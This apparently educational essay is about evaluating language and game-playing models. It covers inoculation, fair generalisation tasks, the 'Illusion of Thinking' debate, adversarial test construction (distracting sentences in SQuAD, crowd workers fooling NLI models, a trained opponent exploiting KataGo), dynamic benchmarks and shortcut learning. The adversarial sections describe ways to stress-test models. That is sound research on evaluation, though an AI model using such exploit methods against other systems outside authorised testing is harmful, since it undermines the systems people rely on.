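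The other models also passed the new test, but they did worse on SNLI. ESIM reached 96.2% on the negated pairs, while its SNLI score fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. This may be because every pair in the retraining set contained "not", so a model could succeed by always reversing the relation between the two words, without checking for a negation. BERT's SNLI score stayed steady, which is evidence against this explanation for BERT. Retesting the models on the pairs without negation would be a more direct check, because a model that always reversed the relation would now get those pairs wrong.

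### What comes after 3, 5, 7?

It is unreasonable to blame a model for choosing one rule when its training data fitted another equally well. In the Stanford lecture that covers MoNLI, Potts asks for the next number in the sequence 3, 5, 7. Someone who thinks the sequence is the odd numbers will say 9, and someone who thinks it is the primes will say 11. Both answers fit the numbers given, so it would be unfair to mark 9 wrong because the questioner had primes in mind.

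Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a test fair if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it requires. Their formal definition covers tasks that a system can solve by combining parts step by step, as in arithmetic. A dataset is fair if a simple learner that memorises each operation separately would master the whole task from it, so the training data must include every operation applied to every input that operation can receive.

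Take the sentences "if p then q" and "if p then not q", where p and q can each be true or false. There are eight cases, but a fair training set needs only four of them:

- if true then false
- if true then not false
- if false then not true
- if false then true

After "not" is applied, these cases cover all four combinations of truth values that "if" can receive. They also show "not" applied to both true and false. Together they determine the other four cases, which the learner has never seen. If the training set left out every case with a true first part, the learner would have no basis for choosing between "if" and other operations that agree on the remaining cases.

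The same researchers built artificial NLI datasets that met this condition. Standard neural networks still failed to generalise as required, and even networks designed for the task made some errors. Missing data could not explain these failures, so they are better evidence of a weakness in the models than a low score on an ordinary challenge set. The condition is limited, though, because the simple learner is given the way the parts of each sentence fit together and the right answer at every step. A network without this information may learn other rules that fit the same data.

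Some of CheckList's results would fail even an informal version of this requirement. BERT and RoBERTa had learned from film reviews labelled only positive or negative. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", and RoBERTa failed on 81.8%. CheckList counted an answer as neutral if the model gave a probability between one third and two thirds that the sentence was positive, but the models' training had not taught them to give neutral sentences such probabilities.

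A failure can be blamed on the model's way of learning only if the task was fair, but fairness isn't necessary for every purpose. Potts notes that very young children and crows can solve certain unfair tasks. For example, when shown two identical shapes, they choose another identical pair over a mismatched one, with almost no training. If the aim is to build a system that generalises as people do, its failure on an unfair task still shows that it differs from people, though not that it misused the evidence it had.

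### Revealing an ability or teaching it

One objection to inoculation is that retraining may teach the ability instead of revealing it. BERT got almost every negated pair wrong before retraining, and its later success can't show that it already understood negation. A customer who used the earlier version would still have received those wrong answers.

The objection is right about the original model, but the method was meant to answer a different question. The first test shows that BERT, as trained on SNLI, can't handle negated pairs like these, and the second shows that it can learn to. When Potts describes the failure as a weakness of the dataset, he is explaining why the original model lacked the ability, which doesn't imply that the model had it.

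Geiger, Richardson and Potts also ran a control that helps separate what BERT had learned before retraining from what retraining added. They gave the same retraining to a version of BERT without general training on large amounts of text, and it reached only 62.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A version with the general training but without training on SNLI reached 96.7%. The retraining items alone were therefore not enough to teach the whole task. BERT already had information about which words are more specific than others, and retraining taught or prompted it to reverse the relation in negated sentences.

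Retraining may also teach a model something narrower than the tester intended. Geiger describes models that were trained to cope with the misleading sentence at the end of a passage. They passed the test but failed again when the sentence was moved to the beginning, apparently because they had learned to ignore the last sentence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, the study behind HANS, found a similar problem in a retrained BERT, which treated passive premises as a sign of non-entailment. After retraining a model, a tester therefore needs new items that differ in kind from those used to retrain it, as the held-out words in MoNLI did.

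Some researchers retrain models on challenge items mainly to improve them. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses such items to reduce question-answering models' reliance on shortcuts. After this retraining, a good score on the same kind of item is only weak evidence of what the model learned from its ordinary training.

### Competence and performance

Linguists make a related distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky made it central to linguistics in the 1960s. People who know English well still lose track of long sentences because memory and attention are limited, so such a slip doesn't show that they don't know the grammar.

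In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should account for restrictions that can make a machine fail but have nothing to do with the ability under test. An image classifier must usually choose from a fixed list of labels, so it will give even a meaningless pattern a confident-looking label. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had shown people such patterns and asked them to choose the label that a machine would give. People picked the machine's label more often than chance, so part of the apparent difference came from the task. Firestone recommends giving people and machines similar restrictions, or adapting the task to each so that it tests the same ability.

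The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf extend this argument to language models. They describe a bias where testers too readily treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, when they would look for another explanation if a person failed. A model may fail because the task makes an extra demand, such as answering a question about a sentence rather than predicting its next word, as in Hu and Levy's experiments. It may also have too little room to write out intermediate steps, or one process inside it may interfere with another that would have produced the right answer. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against the opposite mistake of dismissing a successful method merely because people don't use it.

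Researchers had reported, for example, that language models did worse than people on some sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind pointed out that the people had received instructions and practice, and the models had not. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, large models did better than the people had. Adding examples to the prompt resembles inoculation but doesn't change the model's weights, so testers can use it on commercial models that they cannot retrain.

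The distinction between knowing an answer and producing it could excuse any failure if nobody had to identify the obstacle. A developer who says that a model "really" knows the answer should name what prevents it from answering, remove that obstacle without giving away the answer, and show that the model then succeeds on new items. If the model still fails, the developer has less reason to blame the obstacle. Until someone has run this check, a failure supports the claim that the model cannot do the task under the conditions tested, which may be the ones users care about.

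### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

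The reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse. The Apple researchers concluded that such models have fundamental limits in following exact procedures.

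In "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", a short reply that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author, Alex Lawsen, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that much of the collapse came from the test. The models had to print every move, and a 15-disc solution has 32,767 moves. Even at two tokens (short pieces of text) per move, that would exceed a limit of 64,000 tokens. When he instead asked for a program that would print the moves, several models wrote one. He also noted that some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution, and that the models had received zero for failing to solve them.

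The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for the impossible versions, but the models also failed on smaller versions that had solutions. The objection about length holds for 15 discs but not for ten, where the 1,023 moves would fit comfortably within the limit and accuracy had already collapsed. Writing the program is also a different test, because textbooks have printed programs for the Tower of Hanoi for decades and a model may be able to reproduce one from memory.

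A long answer is also harder to get entirely right, even when it fits. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. It will complete all 127 moves for seven discs in 88% of attempts, but all 1,023 moves for ten discs in 36%. At 99% per move, the figures are 28% and about 0.003%. As in the earlier example of ten-digit numbers, the sudden collapse may come from the scoring rule. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since a model that already knew it would still make occasional slips.

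"Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking", a follow-up by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, supports part of each side's case. They let a model work through the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that it didn't have to give one very long answer, and it still had difficulty at around eight discs. When they excluded the unsolvable versions of the river puzzle, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs of people. The Apple team had therefore found a real weakness in carrying out one long procedure, at least in models from 2025, but its river results depended heavily on the choice of puzzles.

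The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as competence. A person with a pencil and plenty of time can keep the discs in order for a thousand moves, so critics of the models regard accurate execution as part of being able to reason. Defenders reply that most people would also make a mistake somewhere, and would sensibly write a program instead. The failure matters on either view to someone who needs a model to carry out a thousand steps without supervision. Showing the model unfamiliar arrangements of the discs and asking for only the next move would be a better test of whether it understands the puzzle.

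## What adversarial tests support

The Tower of Hanoi puzzles were the same for every model. In an adversarial test, the tester usually keeps trying inputs on one particular model until it fails.

Claims about reliability are often universal, for example that a program understands any ordinary paragraph or can beat any human player. No number of successes proves such a claim, but one failure refutes it. An opponent who searches for failures can find them much faster than a tester who samples at random. If a model fails on one input in a million, a tester who draws 1,000 at random has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an opponent who guesses what the failing inputs have in common may need only a few tries. To refute the claim, a failure has to be reproducible, and the input has to be one the claim covers, with a right answer that competent people accept.

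A failure on an adversarial test shows that the model gets at least one input wrong. People often also conclude that such failures are common (a score claim) or that the failure reveals the rule the model follows (a mechanism claim). Both conclusions need further evidence, and the score claim also needs a stated population of inputs.

Testing with an opponent is older than neural language models. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the interrogator can choose each question in light of the earlier answers. Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, proposed a narrower test in which a forger alters a real sentence, and a model sees both versions in random order and has to pick out the fake. The test needs no hand-labelled data and can compare models based on quite different theories. But the scores depend on the forger. If the forger copies the real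 sentence unchanged, every model scores about 50%, and if the fakes are near-random strings of letters, every model does well. Smith therefore considered a forger good if it defeated the models of its day, but not all to the same degree.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models on SQuAD, a collection of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a stretch of text from the paragraph. They suspected that models looked for a sentence that shared words with the question, whether or not it answered the question. To exploit this, they added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph, in four steps:

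1. A program changes key words in the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
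4. Five crowd workers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

The tester tries the surviving sentences on the model, up to five per question, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. On 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the average F1 score of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the right answer. Twelve of the models were not used to develop the test.

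People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because the test kept the worst of up to five attempts, so one ordinary slip counted as a failure. With one approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while the 16 models averaged 46.6 (calculated from the published scores). Most of the models' loss therefore came from the added sentence, not the repeated attempts.

The failures are real errors. Jia and Liang checked 100 of one model's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question. Failures are also common among SQuAD questions with such a sentence added. The scores are estimates for that population because the researchers started from a random sample and counted every question, including those the model still got right. The scores don't measure how often the models fail on ordinary paragraphs, few of which contain a sentence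 designed to mislead.

The four models studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their failures, while people did so in only 27.3% of theirs. This fits the suspicion that the models rely on words shared with the question. However, in another version of the test, a program searched for ten common English words to add, without drawing on the question, and the models' average score still fell from about 76 to 46. Word matching doesn't easily explain that drop.

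When the program could also use words from the question, the average score fell to 6.7. The resulting strings were gibberish, and many worked mainly on the model they were made for. For example, strings found by searching against one model cut that model's score to 4.8, but the other three models still scored between 46 and 61. The grammatical sentences transferred much better between models, so they are better evidence of a shared weakness.

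Retraining one model on similar items raised its score on the test from 34.8 to 70.4, but the retrained model scored only 39.2 when the added sentence came first and the false answers were different.

The test also changed which models looked best. *Adversarial testing* (Potts, 2020) reports that the leader on ordinary questions fell to fifth, the third-placed model fell to twelfth, and the seventh rose to first. The new leader also came first when every model received the same sentences, so tailoring the sentences to each model doesn't explain its lead. On the image test sets that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, by contrast, the ranking hardly changed.

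### People who try to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to try to fool a model. Each worker received a short passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The worker saw the probability the model gave to each label and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model was wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third broke any tie. Only items that fooled the model and passed this check went into the test set. The researchers then trained a stronger model, using the new data, and began another round. The target was BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third.

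One passage described a Mexican newspaper editor who had been assassinated. The worker wrote that another person "laid waste to" him, and the model answered "neutral" instead of "entailment". The worker guessed that the model didn't recognise the phrase, which is plausible, but the failure doesn't confirm it. To test this, one could replace "laid waste to" with "killed". If the model still failed, the phrase was probably not the problem.

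In the first round, 18.3% of the items people wrote were confirmed model errors, compared with 8.1% in the second round and 8.6% in the third, which used more varied passages. The writers were paid workers who were trying to fool a model and could see its probabilities, so the error rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

The test-set scores can't be read as error rates. BERT scored 0% on the first round's test set because the researchers had kept only items it got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same two older datasets, scored 47.6%.

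The mix of items in the test set can also mislead. Numbers and dates featured in 38% of a sample from the first round. The workers may have written many items about numbers, so this doesn't show that BERT was especially bad with them. To find out, a tester would also need to know how many numerical items BERT got right.

Later models improved only slightly at first. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 48.9% on the second round's test set and 44.4% on the third's, where random guessing would score 33%. A version that saw only the hypotheses scored 46.3% and 42.8%, so reading the passages helped RoBERTa very little. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was barely above chance when given only a few worked examples.

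Dynabench is a website that extended the method to question answering, sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) and hate speech. Kiela and colleagues reported that 33% to 44% of the items collected for each task were confirmed model errors. Their 33% for NLI is hard to reconcile with the overall 9.5% that Nie and colleagues reported for the first three rounds, which supplied nearly all the same items. The two papers may have counted differently. By 2021, models scored higher than people on ordinary SQuAD questions but still scored far lower on questions that people had written to fool a model.

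### An opponent for a Go program

The rules of a game decide who has won, so a program can search for failures without anyone checking the answers. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched this way for failures in KataGo, at the time the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, which one might expect to expose its weaknesses.

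The researchers trained a second network from scratch by having it play KataGo repeatedly. KataGo stayed fixed, and the second network learned only from its own turns. It planned ahead by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, although it couldn't read that network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that didn't look ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the rules KataGo was set to use. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new opponent, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary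 KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the opponent still won 36 games out of 50.

Yet amateurs can beat this opponent. It wins by exploiting a fault in KataGo and is a poor player otherwise.

These games show that a program this strong can lose to a weak player. They don't show that KataGo often loses, because the 97.3% rate comes from games against one opponent trained to beat it. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

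The wins reveal a general weakness in how KataGo plays. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also beat Leela Zero, another strong program, and other people used the trick against several more. The trained opponent itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, so the weakness carried over to other programs better than the exact moves the opponent used to exploit it.

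KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it lost, often until one move before the capture. This supports the claim that it misjudges large rings of stones, but doesn't explain how the misjudgement arises. The researchers used structural evaluation to investigate that, comparing the network's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed or broke the ring. They found strong differences in a few parts of one layer, which they present as a lead for further work.

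In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. By May 2023, the old opponent won none of 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same trick. The 50 losses had shown only that one particular opponent no longer worked. The new attack needed more computing per win, so Wang and colleagues think that training KataGo much more in this way might eventually make exploiting it require too much computing to be practical.

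### A test made of one model's errors

The main objection to adversarial datasets is that a model's failures are a biased sample. Suppose a task has 10,000 items, and a tester builds a test from the 1,000 that model M gets wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on all 10,000 items | Errors shared with M | Accuracy on M's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 90% | 1,000 | 0% |
| N | 90% | 400 | 60% |
| P | 80% | 300 | 70% |

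P is the worst model on the whole task but gets the highest score on the test, while M scores zero despite being tied for best on the whole task. We also can't infer M's accuracy on the whole task from its test score. If the same 1,000 errors had come from a million items, M would be 99.9% accurate and still score zero.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that current models' failures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They worry that a benchmark built from these failures rewards models for being different without being better. P does well because most of its errors are on items the test left out. A developer could seek this advantage by avoiding M's training text. The test also omits skills M has mastered, so it would not penalise a new model that lacked one.

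The Adversarial NLI results show a similar effect. The table gives the accuracies Nie and colleagues reported for each model after training on data from all three rounds. XLNet, another language model from 2019, was not a target in any round.

| Model | Round 1 (written against BERT) | Round 2 (written against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (written against RoBERTa) | Ordinary MultiNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
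| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

RoBERTa beats BERT by 16 points on the round written against BERT, but by less than one point on each of the two rounds written against RoBERTa. XLNet scores highest on both of those rounds, although RoBERTa does better on ordinary items. The rounds also differ in other ways, so the choice of target model may not fully explain why RoBERTa's lead over BERT shrinks.

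Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem more systematically with 18 models and four existing datasets. They filtered out easy items by training many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of random parts of the training data, then removing the test items that most of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until few items qualified for removal. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

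The models' ranking depended on which model was used for filtering, particularly on the two NLI datasets. Models related to the filtering model lost the most. Some of the reordering may be noise, because scores on the filtered NLI items were so close that a few answers could change a model's rank. On the two commonsense question datasets, stronger models still tended to score higher. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same unfairness in two datasets written by people, including Adversarial NLI, but thought they needed more datasets to draw a firm conclusion.

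The filtered tests also contained too many items on which human labellers had disagreed. Selecting items that a model appears to fail has this effect because it also selects mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a task has two possible labels and the key is wrong on 200 of 10,000 items. A model that is right 90% of the time will appear to fail on 1,160 items, and the key is wrong on 180 of those, or about 16%. A model that is right 98% of the time will appear to fail on 392, and the key is wrong on half of them. Mistakes in the key therefore make up a larger share of an adversarial test when the model is better. Having other people check the items, as in Adversarial NLI, removes many of these mistakes. An expert who reviewed samples of its items considered only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

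### Repeated rounds

Kiela and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They reply that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems people will depend on, and that testers don't have to target a single model. Testers can use a group of models with different designs, keep adding new rounds, and score every model on all the rounds as well as on ordinary test sets. In the example, a test built from the errors of M, N and P together would no longer single out M. It could still be unfair to those three when they are compared with a new model, and Kiela and colleagues admit that they can't account for models that don't exist yet.

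Bowman and Dahl suggest a competition in which testers attack several systems separately and compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each. The effort has to be measured under equal conditions. In Adversarial NLI, the average number of tries rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the second, but the limit on tries had also doubled, so the rise overstates the model's improvement.

Repeated rounds of adversarial testing and retraining can produce better models. After four rounds on hate speech, the final Dynabench model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. But the gains can be uneven. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, adding the adversarial items to RoBERTa's training raised its accuracy on a stress test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but barely changed it on the negation and word-overlap tests.

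In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) worked out how far such rounds are guaranteed to help. They assume that developers can train a model with an error rate of at most ε on any mixture of data they receive, and that testers then find all of that model's errors. The next mixture gives equal weight to the original data and to each set of errors found so far. At the end, the models vote on each answer.

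Three rounds reduce error greatly if ε is small. Suppose ε is 1% and the original data represent the whole task. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of the task. Those errors make up half of the second model's data, so the second model can get at most 2% of them wrong without exceeding its 1% limit. The two models share errors on at most 0.02% of the task. By the same reasoning, the third model shares errors with the first on at most 0.03% and with the second on at most 0.06%. The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which is at most 0.11% of the task. In general, the vote's error is at most a constant times ε².

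Further rounds do not improve the guarantee. After 100 rounds, each old set of errors is only about 1% of the mixture, so a new model could get one entire set wrong and still meet its error limit. Shirali and colleagues prove that the error of the vote can stay at ε²/8 or more, regardless of the number of rounds or how the data and votes are weighted. A more complicated design, with three groups of three rounds, improves the guarantee to the order of ε³.

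Items with random labels make this problem worse. If their share is larger than ε, they soon make up a substantial part of the data, because no model can learn to get them right. Phang and colleagues found the same concentration in their filtered tests.

The proofs assume that testers find every error, which real testers don't, so finding errors more thoroughly would not remove the limits. The ε²/8 result describes what can happen in unfavourable cases, and a particular series of rounds could do better. To see whether such cases arise in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 images and 50 times on SNLI sentence pairs. They used only items that an existing model had got right, so an error rate of zero was possible. On both datasets, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero.

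## Why equal scores can come from different rules

A high score on ordinary held-out items can't show that a model learned the rule its developers intended if a shortcut would produce the same score. Most readers see only that score, and when it is high they tend to assume the model learned the intended rule. Models that follow different rules give different answers on some inputs, so a tester who knows which inputs to try can tell them apart.

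### Two ways to score 95%

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, each with two possible answers, and a shortcut gives the right answer on 950 of them. One model always follows the shortcut. Another follows the intended rule but gets a random 5% of items wrong. The table gives the expected number of correct answers for each model.

| Items | Number | Shortcut model | Intended-rule model |
|---|---|---|---|
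| The two rules agree | 950 | 950 (100%) | 902.5 (95%) |
| The two rules diverge | 50 | 0 (0%) | 47.5 (95%) |
| All items | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

The 95% confidence interval for either score is about plus or minus 1.4 points. With 100,000 items from the same source, it would shrink to plus or minus 0.14 points, but we would still expect both models to score 95%.

The two models give different answers to 9.5% of the items. Only the shortcut model is right on half of those items, and only the intended-rule model is right on the other half, so their total scores are equal. A high score limits how far two models can differ on inputs from the same source, since any two models that score 95% on a two-answer test must agree on at least 90% of it. Lower scores allow much more disagreement. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned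 models that are both 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of their predictions, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy with two answers.

The 50 diverging items would be enough to identify each model, but the tester has to suspect the shortcut to pick them out. If the source contains no such items, the tester has to write some, as was done for HANS.

A held-out score can still rule out weak shortcuts. A rule that gets only 67% of a test right can't be the whole explanation for a model that gets 86%.

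### Guessing the label without the premise

A classifier can label many SNLI items correctly without seeing the premise. To build the dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it could not work out what followed from a premise. It still labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, and about 53% of MultiNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would get about 35% on either.

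The classifier picked up the workers' writing habits. To write a hypothesis that had to be true, workers often made the premise vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For a neutral hypothesis they added a reason or a purpose, and for a contradiction they used words such as "nobody" and "no". Length was also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artefacts and suspect that the instructions caused some of them. The instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment of "Two dogs are running through a field", and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

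Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar experiment on ten NLI datasets. Their model, which saw only the hypothesis, did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one of the six, generated automatically from older annotations, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that saw both sentences. It did no better than that guess on the other four, including one with hypotheses such as "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", which a reader can reject without any premise. As Poliak and colleagues acknowledge, rejecting it this way takes knowledge of the world and may be a legitimate part of understanding language, which is harder to argue for counting negations.

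More varied text helped only partly. The premise-blind model scored 55% on MultiNLI, which draws on many genres, compared with 69% on SNLI. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar artefacts in hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models may produce similar patterns in their text.

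### Whether models ignore the premise

A classifier that never sees the premise reveals a fault in the dataset, but it doesn't show whether a model that receives both sentences exploits that fault. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test items into "Easy" items, which their classifier had got right, and "Hard" items, which it had got wrong, then tested three of the best NLI models on both. The strongest scored 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts in the dataset.

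The gap supports them, but less strongly than it first appears. The premise-blind classifier scores 0% on the Hard items by definition, so a model that used only the same clues would do very badly on them. The model scored 72.7%, so it was getting a lot from the premise. The Hard items may also be more difficult for other reasons. Gururangan and colleagues add that most of the models' correct answers were on Easy items, but this would be true of any accurate model, because two thirds of the items were Easy.

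Removing the Easy items would not produce a clean dataset. If the designers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would remain only in neutral and entailed items, and a model could learn to use it as a new clue to those labels.

Editing the premise tests more directly whether a model uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that a premise-blind model had labelled correctly and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed, as in a contrast set. RoBERTa, trained on the same flawed data, could use the new premise and override the clues in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models trained on full inputs did rely on such clues, depending on the task and the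 data. A developer therefore has to run the edited items on the specific model being assessed.

A model can succeed on part of an input without relying on a crude shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave reasoning models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. Letting the models reason first raised their accuracy about half the time, and their written reasoning included attempts to infer the missing question. Inferring a question from its answer options takes some knowledge of the subject, but a good score without the question still means the test is easier than its designers intended.

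### Image questions without the images

Benchmarks for current models have the same weakness. In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers gave leading models questions about images but withheld the images. For every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without the images was more than half the accuracy with them. Part of this accuracy can come from guessing rather than from clues in the text. On a test with four options, a model that scores 45% with images and 25% by guessing without them would fit this result even if the text contained no clues.

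*ScienceArena* (2026) reports a smaller test on 12 olympiad sub-questions, which the researchers picked because the answers were supposed to depend on an image. Twelve systems averaged 72.75% with the image and 49.85% with no visual information.

Designers can write visual tests in which few questions can be answered from the text alone. On the 522 visual tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them. Without the images, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four every time, which suggests lucky guesses at questions with two possible answers. The wording of a few questions did hint at the answer. One asked what had created the "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing, and the model correctly guessed a flash flood and then invented visual evidence for it. A low score without the images rules out shortcuts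 that use only the text, but the model could still be using some irrelevant part of the image.

### One hundred versions of BERT

The premise-blind experiments compare a model with a much cruder one, while McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, compared training runs of the same model. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times with the same data and pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. Both depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training.

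On ordinary MNLI items, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two versions gave the same label to 93.1% of the items. Of the 9,815 items, 6,526 were labelled correctly by every version and 526 were labelled incorrectly by every version. These results gave little reason to treat the versions as different models.

McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS. The table shows the results for the five types of item on which the lexical overlap shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50% on these items.

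| Type of item | Example (not entailed) | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
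| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A score of 0% on swapped sentences is what we would expect from a model that uses only the shortcut. The best version scored 66.2%, which is too low for a model that reliably works out who visited whom. So the experiment, unlike the 95% example, doesn't include a model that learned the intended rule, but it does show that models with almost the same held-out score can differ greatly in how far they follow a shortcut.

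MNLI accuracy could hardly have revealed the difference. The HANS study found that the overlap shortcut fails on only 261 of MNLI's roughly 400,000 training items. If the held-out items have a similar mix, a model that gets every such item wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

The reverse experiment gave a similar result. *UNMASK* trained BERT to rely less on shortcuts that its method had identified. Accuracy on the HANS overlap items rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, though it varied widely between runs. MNLI accuracy fell slightly, from 84.6% to 83.7%, so choosing by MNLI score would have favoured the model that did worse on HANS.

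Activations can distinguish the versions even on ordinary items. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found that the ten best and ten worst versions on the overlap items differed mainly in their later layers.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that make close to the fewest possible errors on data from the training source. A held-out test can confirm that the finished model is one of these. Underspecification causes trouble when these models behave differently on other data, because nothing in the procedure favours the better ones. Similarly, a system of two equations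 with three unknowns has many solutions and gives no reason to choose one.

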